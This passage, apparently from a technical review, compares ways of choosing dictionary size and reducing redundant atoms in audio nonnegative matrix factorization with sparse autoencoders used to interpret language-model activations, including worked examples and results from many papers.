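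The count that maximizes this score may differ from the number of notes. The method used 34 atoms for a synthesized clarinet piece with 21 different notes, and 42 for a Bach invention with 36. Some of the extra atoms represented how notes change over time. The counts for the three recordings also fell in another test with stronger smoothing, less data and shorter windows.

The method did less well in two comparisons on the four-note piano recording, both made by researchers with a competing method. Dikmen and Févotte found that its results depended more on the random start than those of their own method. They chose the best of 200 starts for it and the best of 20 for theirs, but it still spread one note over several atoms. In Tan and Févotte's test, it kept about five atoms and merged the hammer sounds with a note.

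*Beta Process Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Music* (Liang, Hoffman and Ellis, 2013) added an on/off switch for every atom at every moment. Each atom has its own probability of being on, and the prior keeps most of these probabilities near zero. For a short synthesized clip with five piano notes and five clarinet notes, the program started with 512 atoms and kept seven. It merged notes that always occurred together, as Smaragdis and Brown's program had merged the G and the B flat. Even a program that chooses K automatically therefore needs varied data to separate notes.

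For a woodwind quintet, this method kept 46 atoms, whereas gamma-process NMF kept 31. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity, since a description with fewer active atoms at each moment needs a richer dictionary. With shorter, non-overlapping windows, the counts fell to 29 and 20. The counts therefore depend on the settings and the prior as well as the recording.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) notes that an on/off prior has no way to mark two atoms as redundant, even if they point in almost the same direction. It proposes placing a clustering prior on the atoms themselves.

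### Relevance weights applied to the earlier SAE examples

Nobody appears to have trained a large SAE with one relevance weight per atom, but the log(uₖ + b) formula shows what the L2 version of the penalty would do in the examples where L1 favours compounds and absorption. The calculations below assume exact reconstruction, b = 1 and the best scaling of each atom.

Take Leask and colleagues' three colours and three shapes, and suppose each of the nine combinations occurs 100 times. Six atoms, one for each colour and shape, cost 17.4. Nine atoms, one for each combination, cost 24.5. For Chanin and colleagues' parent and child features, take 1,000 inputs, with the parent alone in 200 and with the child in 50. The faithful pair of atoms costs 4.91 and the absorbed pair 5.12. In both cases, the penalty favours the separate features, whereas L1 favours the compounds. (For parent and child, the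 preference reverses if they occur together much more often than the parent occurs alone.)

The same formula can remove atoms for rare features. Suppose a feature of size 1 occurs on ten tokens out of a million. Removing its atom adds only 5 to the total error (half the squared error on each of ten tokens). But c is about 500,000, so keeping the atom adds more than 700,000 to the penalty. The formula would keep the atom only if the assumed noise variance φ were below about 0.000007. This happens because the prior gives an atom's activations the same expected size on every token. A prior with a separate probability that the atom is active suits rare features better, though it would not remove near-copies.

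Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to this kind of pruning. They replace each atom with a group of directions and penalize the group's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which can remove unneeded directions. They prove that a single group gives the lowest loss in an idealized case with one multi-dimensional feature. On GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, their SAEs had less absorption than ordinary ones. The penalty adapts the number of directions within each group, but not the number of groups.

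### Description length as a way to choose the width

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose between SAEs by treating each one as a code. Suppose a sender wants to transmit hidden vectors to someone who already has the decoder. For each active atom, the sender must transmit its number in the dictionary and its activation. With L0 active atoms, D atoms in the dictionary and B bits for each activation, the cost per token is at most about

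L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For one GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 atoms, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers of the hidden vector at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Adding them gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405. The comparison is also unfair to the other two codes, which are exact, while the SAE explains 93% of the variance.

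In this formula, doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active atom. For the GPT-2 SAE, doubling therefore reduces the number of bits only if the average number of active atoms falls from 65 to about 62 at the same error. The formula omits the bits needed to send the dictionary itself because they are sent only once and become negligible over enough tokens.

Minimizing description length also limits some kinds of splitting, because an extra atom for a combination of features shortens the description only if the combination is common enough. Suppose two features each occur in 10% of inputs. Counting only the bits that record which atoms are active, two separate atoms need 0.94 bits per input. Adding a third atom for the combination always lowers the number of active atoms, but it raises the total to 0.95 bits if the features are independent. If they occur together in 5% of inputs, the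 third atom lowers the total to 0.86 bits.

However, it does not prevent absorption in the parent and child example. When the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the faithful atoms take 1.10 bits and the absorbed ones take 1.01. If the code sends information about the child only when the parent is present, the faithful description takes 0.99 bits and becomes the shorter one. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend codes of this kind for hierarchical features.

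To select a width, one method fixes an acceptable reconstruction error, trains a set of SAEs that meet it, and rounds their activations as coarsely as the error allows. It then selects the SAE with the shortest description length. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the selected SAE had atoms that looked like pen strokes. Wider and sparser SAEs had atoms close to whole digits, and narrower ones had atoms that looked like small fragments.

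This is the clearest case of choosing an SAE's width from the data, but the data were images of digits. For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared one existing SAE with two extreme codes and did not search for the best width. The search also takes a lot of compute, since it requires training many SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy of the activations to the training loss, so that a single run could find a short description.

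### Feature counts that level off

If splitting can continue indefinitely, the number of features found will grow with the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) tested whether this number stops growing. It counted features by calculating each atom's share of the total activation over all inputs and taking the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four equally active atoms give a count of 4, while one atom with 97% of the activation and three with 1% each give about 1.2. If every atom splits into two equally active atoms, the count doubles.

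They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three small tasks, each of which was to determine whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. They then trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With an L1 weight of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it was still growing at the largest dictionary size, which they attribute to feature splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed all the features, so the plateau at that weight can't be used to estimate how many features the network has.

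The result shows that a finite count is possible under an ordinary SAE loss. The L1 term alone does not guarantee one, because L1 is the same for one atom and for two exact copies. A plateau also does not show that the atoms match the network's features, since a count that includes compounds and absorbed atoms could level off too. Bereska and colleagues warn that the absolute count depends on the SAE's configuration, and they recommend using it mainly to compare networks under the same configuration.

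The count also gives little weight to rare atoms. In one layer of Pythia 70M, about 21,000 atoms were active at least sometimes, but the effective count was 5,600. The other 15,400 aren't necessarily surplus, because an atom for a rare name may be the only one for that name even though it adds little to the count.

### Variational autoencoders

Variational autoencoders are the closest neural counterpart to Dikmen and Févotte's method, because their loss is also a bound on the marginal likelihood. The encoder produces a mean and a variance for each activation, and the decoder receives a random sample with that mean and variance. One term in the loss pushes each mean toward 0 and each variance toward 1.

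*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) explains how this prunes atoms. An activation that the decoder doesn't need becomes pure noise, so the decoder learns to multiply it by zero. That blocks it for every input, including inputs where it might have been useful. In an SAE, however, most atoms should be inactive on any one token but available for others. Lu and colleagues therefore multiply each sample by 1 minus its standard deviation before decoding. This factor is close to 0 for a noisy activation and close to 1 for a precise one, so the network can turn off an atom on one input without blocking it on the rest.

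Lu and colleagues tested this on points from three flat 4-dimensional regions in a 40-dimensional space. An ordinary variational autoencoder used 13 active dimensions for every region, close to the three regions' combined total of 12. SAEs with an L1 penalty used between 8 and 11, and the modified network used 5, 4 and 4 for the three regions. On hidden vectors from a small Pythia model, the modified network used 22.5 active atoms per token on average and had a lower error than a TopK SAE with 30. These figures measure how many atoms each input needs, not the size of the dictionary. Lu and colleagues did not examine what the atoms represent.

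Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained much worse results when they combined sampling with TopK. On a one-layer language model, the noise changed which atoms the encoder selected, rather than blurring the distinction between nearly identical atoms and leading to more general ones, as they had hoped. Two passes over the same token often had little more overlap in their selected atoms than random choice would give. The variance explained fell from 90% to 33% at the weakest non-zero setting of the noise penalty, and removing the penalty recovered only 4% of the loss. Sampling may have done less damage in Lu and colleagues' network because that network has no TopK step and suppresses the noise of inactive atoms.

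Baker and Li also showed that a common version of the method, with the variance fixed at 1 and no sampling, is a TopK SAE with an energy penalty. This penalty is lower when two copies of an atom share its activity than when one atom carries all of it, so it should not prune. Their measurements agree. In the plain TopK SAE, 75% of the atoms were active less than a tenth as often as they would be under equal use. With the energy penalty, almost none were, so the penalty spread activity over more of the dictionary.

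### Pruned atoms and dead latents

Many SAEs contain atoms that are never active, usually called dead latents. Relevance weights remove an atom when its contribution to the fit, over the whole recording, does not justify its penalty, but a dead latent can arise without any such comparison. Shi and colleagues explain that an atom that stops being active gets little opportunity to learn. It may have had a poor starting direction, and a useful feature may still lack an atom, so a dead latent does not necessarily mean that the dictionary had too many atoms.

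SAE designers therefore try to revive dead atoms. In Baker and Li's setup, an atom counts as dead after 1,000 tokens without being selected. An extra loss then trains up to 256 dead atoms to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. This is the opposite of pruning, and it makes the number of live atoms depend partly on how well the revival works. The number also depends on the threshold for counting an atom as dead. In their plain TopK SAE, 99% of the atoms were active at least once in a million tokens, including most of the 75% that were rarely used.

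The number of dead atoms may still help estimate dictionary size. Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed on MNIST that this number began to rise at about the same dictionary width as the description length did, but they did not test this systematically. Pruning in NMF can also go wrong, since a poor random start can lead it to remove or merge an atom needed to model the recording. For both methods, it is worth checking whether an inactive atom reappears in other runs before treating it as surplus.

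Researchers still choose SAE sizes by training several. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tried five sizes from about 4,000 to 64,000 atoms on four models. They taught each model facts about fictional authors and suppressed the atoms most specific to one author. They measured selectivity by dividing the rise in the model's loss on that author by the rise in its loss on the others. This ratio rose from 3.1 with the smallest dictionary to 6.1 with the largest for Llama 3.2 1B, but fell from 2.3 to 2.0 for GPT-2 Small. They list methods that adapt the size to the model and the task as future work.

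## Penalising the dictionary as well as the activations

Relevance weights remove an atom when its total use is too small to offset the penalty for keeping it, but they don't account for the directions in which the atoms point. Other penalties act on those directions. In audio, minimum-volume NMF draws the atoms toward one another, while the main such penalty for SAEs pushes them apart. Researchers credit both with reducing redundancy, although the two penalties are exact opposites for a pair of atoms.

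### The narrowest cone around the data

In an exact factorization, every column of the spectrogram is a sum of atoms with non-negative activations. If each atom is an arrow from the origin, all the possible sums fill a cone, and the data must lie inside it. Many different cones can hold the same data, because an atom can often swing outward without leaving any of the data outside. Valentin Leplat, Nicolas Gillis and Andersen Ang therefore look for the cone that fits most tightly. In *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF*, they scale each atom so that its entries sum to one and add this penalty to the reconstruction error:

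λ log det(WᵀW + δI).

The matrix WᵀW contains the inner products between atoms, and its determinant is the square of the volume they span. For two unit-length atoms with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c².

| Cosine similarity | Determinant | Its logarithm | Logarithm with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −3.92 | 1.11 |

The penalty falls as the atoms approach each other, and without δ it would fall to minus infinity as they became identical. The reconstruction error limits how close they get, because a cone that is too narrow leaves some of the data outside. A tight cone also tends to make the activations sparser, since a moment on one face of the cone needs only the atoms at the edges of that face.

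### Conditions for recovering the true atoms

Leplat and colleagues prove that the smallest cone gives the true atoms and activations, apart from their order and scale, under three conditions. The factorization must be exact, with no noise. K must be correct, and no atom may be a weighted sum of the others. The activations must also be "sufficiently scattered". For three atoms, this can be pictured as a triangle with an atom at every corner. Each moment is a point in the triangle, once its activations are rescaled to sum to one. The outline around these points must enclose the circle that touches all three sides, so some moments must lie on each side, where one atom is inactive. The condition also includes a technical rule that excludes some borderline cases.

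This condition is less demanding than requiring every note to sound alone. If we ignore noise and hammer sounds, the pairs in the four-note piano recording can satisfy it, provided the balance within each pair shifts so that each note is sometimes the louder one. With only two atoms, however, each must occur alone. For any number of atoms, the condition fails if one never occurs without another, as "short" never occurs without an initial S.

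Real recordings contain noise, and even a tiny amount can change the answer greatly when the activations only just meet the condition. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) proves approximate recovery under low noise if the points spread beyond the circle by some margin. Doubling the number of atoms, K, divides the noise level its main theorem allows by about 23 if everything else stays the same. The proof allows atoms with negative entries, which brings it closer to SAEs, but it still requires the correct K and independent atoms.

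### Tests with too many atoms

The theorem doesn't cover a dictionary with surplus atoms, so the evidence for pruning comes from experiments. Leplat and colleagues compared plain, sparse and minimum-volume NMF, all with the Kullback-Leibler measure, on the first bar of "Mary Had a Little Lamb", which has three notes and lasts 4.7 seconds. With K = 3, all three methods separated the notes. With K = 7, plain and sparse NMF split the notes across all seven atoms. Minimum-volume NMF kept one atom for each note and one for hammer noise, and set the activations of the other three to zero.

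They then used the first 30 seconds of Glenn Gould's recording of a Bach prelude, which contain 13 different notes. With K = 16, minimum-volume NMF set three atoms to zero, and the main frequencies of the remaining 13 matched the notes. The other two methods again used every atom. Unlike the three-note tune, the prelude produced no separate hammer atom.

A mixture of bass and drums allowed a comparison with the true sources. The table gives the SDR in decibels for K = 2.

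| Method | Bass | Drums |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NMF | −4.3 | 8.0 |
| Sparse NMF | −4.7 | 7.9 |
| Minimum-volume NMF | −1.1 | 9.6 |

The bass remained poor, with a negative score, which means that the errors have more energy than the source. Leplat and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed spectrum per instrument is too simple for these sounds. On a separate score for artefacts in the drums, minimum-volume NMF reached only 10.1 decibels, while the other two methods reached about 15.

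Three short pieces of audio are a small sample. For each one, Leplat and colleagues kept the best of five random starts and chose the penalty weights for the sparse and minimum-volume methods by hand, after trying a wide range. Choosing the weights would be harder for someone who doesn't know the notes. They also say that a proof of automatic pruning "remains elusive".

Volume alone doesn't explain why the surplus atoms disappeared. Two identical atoms span no volume, so the penalty might be expected to favour copies. A made-up example suggests that the scaling of the atoms matters. Suppose a note has ten equal peaks among 257 frequencies, the number used for the tune, and the dictionary has one spare atom. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the penalty before multiplying by λ is:

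| Use of the spare atom | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A flat spectrum that is never active | 0.10 |
| A copy of the note | 0.18 |
| Half of the note's peaks, with the other half in the first atom | 0.36 |

Every option rebuilds the note exactly. The flat spectrum has the lowest penalty because it is the shortest vector whose entries sum to one. This matches the experiment on the tune, where the three unused atoms had flat spectra.

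Ang, Bin Hamed and De Sterck (2024), in *Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, argue that the log-determinant gives no information once the atoms are dependent, even with δ. In this example, however, the penalty still differs between dictionaries, at 0.26 for three copies of the note and 0.10 for the note with two flat spares. Their own method penalises the distance between every pair of atoms, so surplus atoms become copies that a program can recognise and merge.

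A volume penalty can also damage real atoms. Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026), in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, tested it on aerial images that record many wavelengths of light for each pixel, where each atom is the spectrum of a material. In an image of water, soil and trees, with K = 3, a strong enough penalty set one of the three atoms to zero. In another image, the penalty distorted the spectrum of water, which reflects so little light that errors in it add little to the loss. The penalty could distort the spectrum of a quiet instrument for the same reason. Vu Thanh and Gillis scale the activations, whereas Leplat and colleagues chose to scale the atoms, partly because loud sources would otherwise dominate the volume term.

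### Penalties that push SAE atoms apart

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on similar decoder directions to a BatchTopK SAE. At each training step, the method shuffles the atoms into groups of about 8,000 and squares each atom's highest cosine similarity with any other atom in its group. The penalty is the average of these squares. Working in groups avoids comparing every pair in the dictionary at each step, and because the groups are reshuffled each time, any pair can still be compared during training.

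In the earlier example of "the" in algebra and in topology, the two specialised atoms gave a lower loss than the general atom and two detail atoms. A penalty weight above about 0.06 would reverse this. The two specialised atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so each adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the average, whereas the general and detail atoms are perpendicular to one another and add nothing.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 atoms and 70 active per token, OrtSAE reduced measured absorption by 65% compared with BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 20 of two models:

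| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Average similarity to nearest atom | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.35 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.11 | 0.095 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 76.9% | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.11 | 0.070 |
| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.15 | 0.022 |

OrtSAE more than halves absorption and loses less than one percentage point of explained variance. But Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption, even though their atoms are slightly more alike. So similarity between atoms can't be the only cause of absorption, and a low average similarity doesn't show that absorption is gone.

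Korznikov and colleagues also report that a meta-SAE, trained to break the atoms into simpler pieces, explained 15% less of the variance in OrtSAE's atoms than in BatchTopK's. This is weaker evidence, because vectors that training has pushed apart are harder to summarize with a small dictionary. A more informative example is a BatchTopK atom that was active only on the word "Queen" and was close to a sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

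Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, tested OrtSAE while developing a competing method. They trained each type of SAE from five random starts on Gemma 2 2B, with 100 active atoms per token. Average absorption was 0.19 for BatchTopK and 0.08 for OrtSAE, so a second group has reproduced the reduction in absorption. The evidence on splitting is much weaker, because the average number of atoms per first letter was 1.10 for BatchTopK and 1.06 for OrtSAE, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

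Jin and colleagues' penalty also depends on how strongly the atoms are active. For each atom and its nearest neighbour, it adds the square roots of their total squared activations over a batch, then multiplies the sum by their squared cosine similarity. OrtSAE penalizes common and rare atoms equally, but absorption lowers the loss more when the child feature is common, so a fixed penalty may be too weak for common pairs and too strong for rare ones. Jin and colleagues also worry that a strong penalty could move a rare atom away from a good direction before it has settled. Their method reduced absorption to 0.07, but its range overlaps with OrtSAE's. When they removed the similarity factor, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse, because the penalty also acted on unrelated atoms. They warn that even with this factor, the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions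 are moderately similar.

Other designs change what the penalty compares. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) pushes the encoder vector of each top-level atom to be perpendicular to the decoder vectors of the others, which discourages the dictionary from using several atoms for one concept, such as "dog". *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes an atom if a few directions from a small second dictionary can rebuild it. This could catch compound atoms that comparing atoms in pairs would miss. For example, an atom that combines ten perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each, but those ten directions together rebuild it exactly.

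### Two answers from the same data

For two atoms of length one, minimum-volume NMF lowers 1 − c², while OrtSAE lowers c². Suppose some hidden vectors in a plane point east and the rest point north-east. Two dictionaries rebuild them exactly:

| Atoms | Determinant | Squared cosine similarity | Active atoms for a north-east vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and north | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| East and north-east | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

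The volume penalty selects east and north-east, and the orthogonality penalty selects east and north. The data doesn't show which pair matches the model's features. If east means "starts with S" and north means "short", the volume penalty has caused absorption. If the model's features are instead east and north-east, 45 degrees apart, the orthogonality penalty has produced an east atom that is active on inputs without the east feature.

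Only a vector pointing north would resolve the ambiguity, because the cone would then have to span a right angle. The same ambiguity arises in the piano passage where the high note never sounds alone. Minimum-volume NMF resolves it by assuming that the atoms occur separately often enough, and OrtSAE resolves it by assuming that features are nearly perpendicular.

The penalties also differ in the redundancy they reduce, which is overlap between the atoms' activations for the volume penalty and overlap between their directions for OrtSAE's. Vu Thanh and Gillis show that in an exact factorization with independent atoms, minimizing the volume of the atoms is equivalent to maximizing the volume of their activations. Any change that mixes the atoms requires the inverse change in the activations, so one volume shrinks by the same factor as the other grows. In the example, the two closer atoms are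 never active together, but the perpendicular atoms are both active for every north-east vector.

The equivalence no longer holds when there is noise or there are surplus atoms. Vu Thanh and Gillis fitted six atoms to an image with three main materials. With careful tuning, minimizing the atoms' volume set the three extra atoms to zero. Maximizing the activations' volume instead split the trees into three kinds and the soil into two. When they added the pieces of each material back together, the map of the water was slightly cleaner than with three atoms.

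Orthogonality would be a poor assumption for most musical sounds, because two spectra are orthogonal only if they have no frequency in common. SAE atoms can have negative entries, so they can be orthogonal while using all the same dimensions, but the model's features may not be orthogonal. According to Dorrell, sparse coding can keep two features at any angle if each still covers its full range of activation while the other is inactive. Penalising similarity could push such features away from their true directions.

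Atoms can also be similar because the SAE has the wrong number of active atoms per input. In artificial data, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that atoms mixed several features when this number was too high or too low, and that the average similarity between atoms was lowest when it was correct. Penalising similarity directly might hide this warning sign without correcting the number of active atoms.

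### More atoms than dimensions

The recovery theorem for minimum-volume NMF does not apply to an overcomplete dictionary, because the atoms of such a dictionary can't all be independent. The hidden vectors of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 65,536 atoms always have a determinant of zero, however well they match the model's features. The cone can also stop constraining the atoms, because it can contain every possible data point. For example, the cone of three arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, covers the whole plane.

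Adding δ makes the determinant positive again, but it then measures only how evenly the whole dictionary covers the space. For example, a dictionary of four atoms in a plane could have two copies of east and two of north, or it could have east, north, north-east and north-west. Both dictionaries have a determinant of 9 when δ = 1, so the penalty can't distinguish exact copies from four different directions.

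A penalty on the squared similarities of all pairs also fails to distinguish the two dictionaries, since they add up to 2 in both. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains SAEs with a penalty of this general form, on the squared inner products of decoder vectors. OrtSAE's penalty does distinguish the two dictionaries, because it depends only on each atom's similarity to its nearest neighbour. It is 1 for the dictionary with copies and 0.5 for the other.

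*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an overcomplete dictionary cannot be perfectly orthogonal. The unavoidable overlap can still be small. For 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, a standard lower bound on the average squared cosine similarity is 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical similarity of about 0.02. If the directions were random, an atom's nearest neighbour would have a similarity of about 0.09. OrtSAE's average of 0.11 for layer 20 is close to that, so its dictionary still has room for nearly perpendicular features.

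Independence is also easier to achieve among the atoms active on a single token, because seventy atoms can all be perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions, while the whole dictionary can't be. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses this in an SAE that selects atoms one at a time. After each choice, the SAE subtracts that atom's contribution and looks for another that explains what remains. Atoms used together therefore tend to be nearly perpendicular, but atoms that serve as alternatives can stay similar.

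A volume penalty could work locally in the same way, on small groups of independent atoms, but nobody appears to have tested this on an SAE. It would still need inputs in which the features of a group occur separately. The first-letter task doesn't provide such inputs, so the narrowest cone would contain the absorbed atom.

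## Using a very large dictionary on purpose

Relevance weights and volume penalties are both meant to produce a dictionary of the right size. Engineers who have a separate recording of each source can often skip finding that size. They train a large dictionary for each source, then use the dictionaries' labels to group the pieces by source.

### One labelled dictionary per source

The program first trains a separate dictionary on recordings of each source, such as a single speaker. To separate a mixture, it puts the dictionaries side by side, keeps all the atoms fixed and solves only for the activations. For each spectrogram cell, it then adds up what each source's atoms contribute and gives the source that share of the mixture in the cell, which doesn't require anyone to know what any single atom represents.

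The low and high notes from the earlier example can stand for two instruments, a bass with the spectrum (2, 0, 1, 0) and a flute with (0, 3, 0, 1). When both play, the mixture is (2, 3, 1, 1). If the flute's dictionary holds its one correct atom, each of these bass dictionaries can rebuild the mixture exactly:

| Bass dictionary | Bass activations | Estimated bass |
|---|---|---|
| One atom, (2, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
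| Two identical copies of that atom | 0.3 and 0.7 | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
| Two fragments, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
| Four atoms, one for each frequency | Many possible values | Anything from (2, 0, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 1, 1) |

Copies and fragments would spoil a transcription, but they don't change the separated bass. The last dictionary harms the separation because it can also rebuild the flute. If the flute atom has an activation of only 0.5, the bass atoms can supply the missing (0, 1.5, 0, 0.5), and the error is still zero.

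A sparsity penalty helps here. With atoms of length one, the coefficients needed to rebuild the flute have an L1 norm of 3.16 with the flute atom and 4 with the single-frequency bass atoms, so the penalty favours the flute atom. But if the bass can play a note with the same spectrum as the flute's, we can't tell from the error or the penalty which instrument played it. Speech and background noise often overlap in this way, since a consonant such as "s" resembles a short burst of broadband noise. In *Sparse NMF*, Le Roux, Weninger and Hershey (2015) used atoms that cover nine successive windows, because sounds that look alike in one window may develop differently over time.

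Larger dictionaries improved separation in an early test on speech. *Single-Channel Speech Separation using Sparse Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Schmidt and Olsson, 2006) trained dictionaries of 70 to 560 atoms for each of eight speakers, with an L1 penalty, and used them to separate 64 mixtures of two sentences. The results kept improving up to 560 atoms, or seven per frequency band in the spectrograms.

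They also split the dictionaries deliberately. A speech recogniser cut the training sentences into phonemes (individual speech sounds), and the program learned a small dictionary for each phoneme and joined the dictionaries together. Learning took a few seconds per phoneme, compared with about half an hour for a speaker's whole dictionary. The signal-to-noise ratio of the separated voices fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 decibels for speakers of opposite sex, and from 4.8 to 4.3 for speakers of the same sex.

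The lower scores for speakers of the same sex fit Schmidt and Olsson's condition that the dictionaries must be "diverse enough". The extreme case is a mixture of two sentences by one person, because both sentences need the same dictionary and the labels can't distinguish them. When the two sentences were equally loud, a speech recogniser identified 45% of the target words after separating these mixtures, compared with 71% for speakers of opposite sex. Human listeners also did worse on these mixtures (54% compared with 86%), so the dictionaries are not the only cause.

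### Recorded sounds as atoms

If a dictionary can be large, the program may not need to learn it. It can instead use pieces of the training recordings as atoms, which audio researchers call exemplars. Smaragdis, Shashanka and Raj tested this in *A Sparse Non-Parametric Approach for Single Channel Separation of Known Sounds*, using mixtures of a man and a woman speaking. They had about 25 seconds of training speech per person, or roughly 780 windows, and compared a dictionary of these windows with learned dictionaries of 5 to 320 atoms.

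The learned dictionaries performed best at around 80 atoms and got worse beyond that, while the full set of exemplars clearly beat them all. Larger dictionaries always did better when the training data included the sentences in the mixture, so the decline came from applying them to new speech. Size alone does not explain the exemplars' advantage. When Smaragdis and colleagues kept only the loudest 20% of the windows as exemplars, a learned dictionary of the same size scored about half as high.

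Smaragdis and colleagues attribute this to the way learned atoms can combine into sounds the source never makes. A flute plays one note at a time, for instance, but a dictionary with an atom for each of its notes can also build chords. The program may then assign part of a guitar chord to the flute. They therefore added a penalty that favours very few active atoms, ideally one per source at any moment. Each estimate is then close to a sound the source made, though the sum of the estimates matches the mixture less exactly.

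Schmidt and Olsson's learned dictionaries kept improving as they grew far beyond 80 atoms. The sparsity penalty during training may be one reason, but the two studies also differed in their speech, spectrograms and amount of training data.

Exemplars can carry more detailed labels than the name of a source. Gemmeke, Virtanen and Hurmalainen (2011), in *Exemplar-based sparse representations for noise robust automatic speech recognition*, built a dictionary from 4,000 pieces of speech and 4,000 pieces of noise to recognise spoken digits. Each window of a speech exemplar was labelled with the part of a digit it came from. The program added up these labels, weighted by the activations, so many exemplars of "two" could count as evidence for that digit.

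With noise 5 decibels louder than the speech, the method recognised up to 57% of the digits, far more than the other methods in the test. The figure was 37% for four kinds of noise missing from the dictionary. The two halves of the dictionary also represented some of each other's sounds. Estimates of the noise often contained leftover speech, and noise exemplars were sometimes active on clean recordings. Gemmeke and colleagues give this as one possible reason why the method reached at most 96.6% on clean speech, while their exemplar-based noise filter reached about 99.3%.

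Finding the activations takes more time and memory as the dictionary grows, which limits its size. Marták, Kelz and Widmer (2022), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Signal Mixtures with Differentiable Dictionaries*, raise this objection to a method that uses a piano dictionary of thousands of stored windows and sums the activations of all the windows from each note. They also point out that stored windows can't rebuild every new sound. If a note on an unfamiliar piano lies outside the cone of the stored examples, the error rises and the summed activation for that note is weaker.

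### A scaling error in sparse NMF

By 2015, many audio researchers believed that exemplars worked at least as well as learned sparse dictionaries. Le Roux and colleagues traced part of that belief to a mistake in how people had programmed the sparsity penalty. They compared dictionaries of randomly chosen exemplars, dictionaries learned with a common ad hoc method, and dictionaries learned with the penalty correctly scaled.

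The task came from the second CHiME challenge, a public competition in separating speech from noise. The speech was sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with added room echo and household noise such as children, appliances and television. Each method used one dictionary for speech and one for noise, each with either 100 or 1,000 atoms. The test used speakers and noise recordings that were not in the training data.

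The table gives the SDR in decibels on the test recordings, with 1,000 atoms per source. The first two columns show the noisiest and the cleanest of six conditions.

| Method | Noise 6 dB louder | Speech 9 dB louder | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed mixture | −2.27 | 6.60 | 2.34 |
| Exemplars | 3.01 | 13.67 | 8.54 |
| Ad hoc sparse NMF | 3.60 | 12.16 | 8.24 |
| Correctly scaled sparse NMF | 5.48 | 14.61 | 10.10 |

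On average, the ad hoc method did slightly worse than exemplars, which need no training, while the correct method beat both by more than 1.5 decibels. Le Roux and colleagues gave no test scores for 100 atoms, but on a separate development set, each method scored best with 1,000. The correct method's lead over the ad hoc one was smaller on that set, at 1.1 to 1.5 decibels depending on the comparison, but it appeared at both dictionary sizes and with all three error measures, except at some very high penalty weights.

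The mistake concerns the arbitrary scale of an atom. Suppose a sound has size 10, the dictionary has one atom of length one, and the loss is half the squared error plus twice the activation. One round of the ad hoc method then goes as follows:

1. It finds the best activation, which is 8. The error term is 2 and the penalty is 16, so the loss is 18.
2. It updates the atom without considering the penalty. The atom grows to length 1.25, because 1.25 × 8 = 10 removes the error.
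3. It shrinks the atom back to length one and raises the activation to 10 to compensate. The error is still zero, but the penalty is now 20.

The last two steps undid the penalty's effect and raised the loss from 18 to 20. In a real training run on speech by Le Roux and colleagues, the total loss of the ad hoc method began to rise after a few rounds, and they stopped it there. The loss of the correct method fell steadily.

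The correct method divides every atom by its length inside the loss. Making an atom longer then doesn't change the loss, so an update can only change the atom's direction. In the example, no other direction is better, so the activation stays at 8. Schmidt and Olsson had already used this form of the loss in 2006, but the ad hoc version was tempting because it needed only a small change to ordinary NMF.

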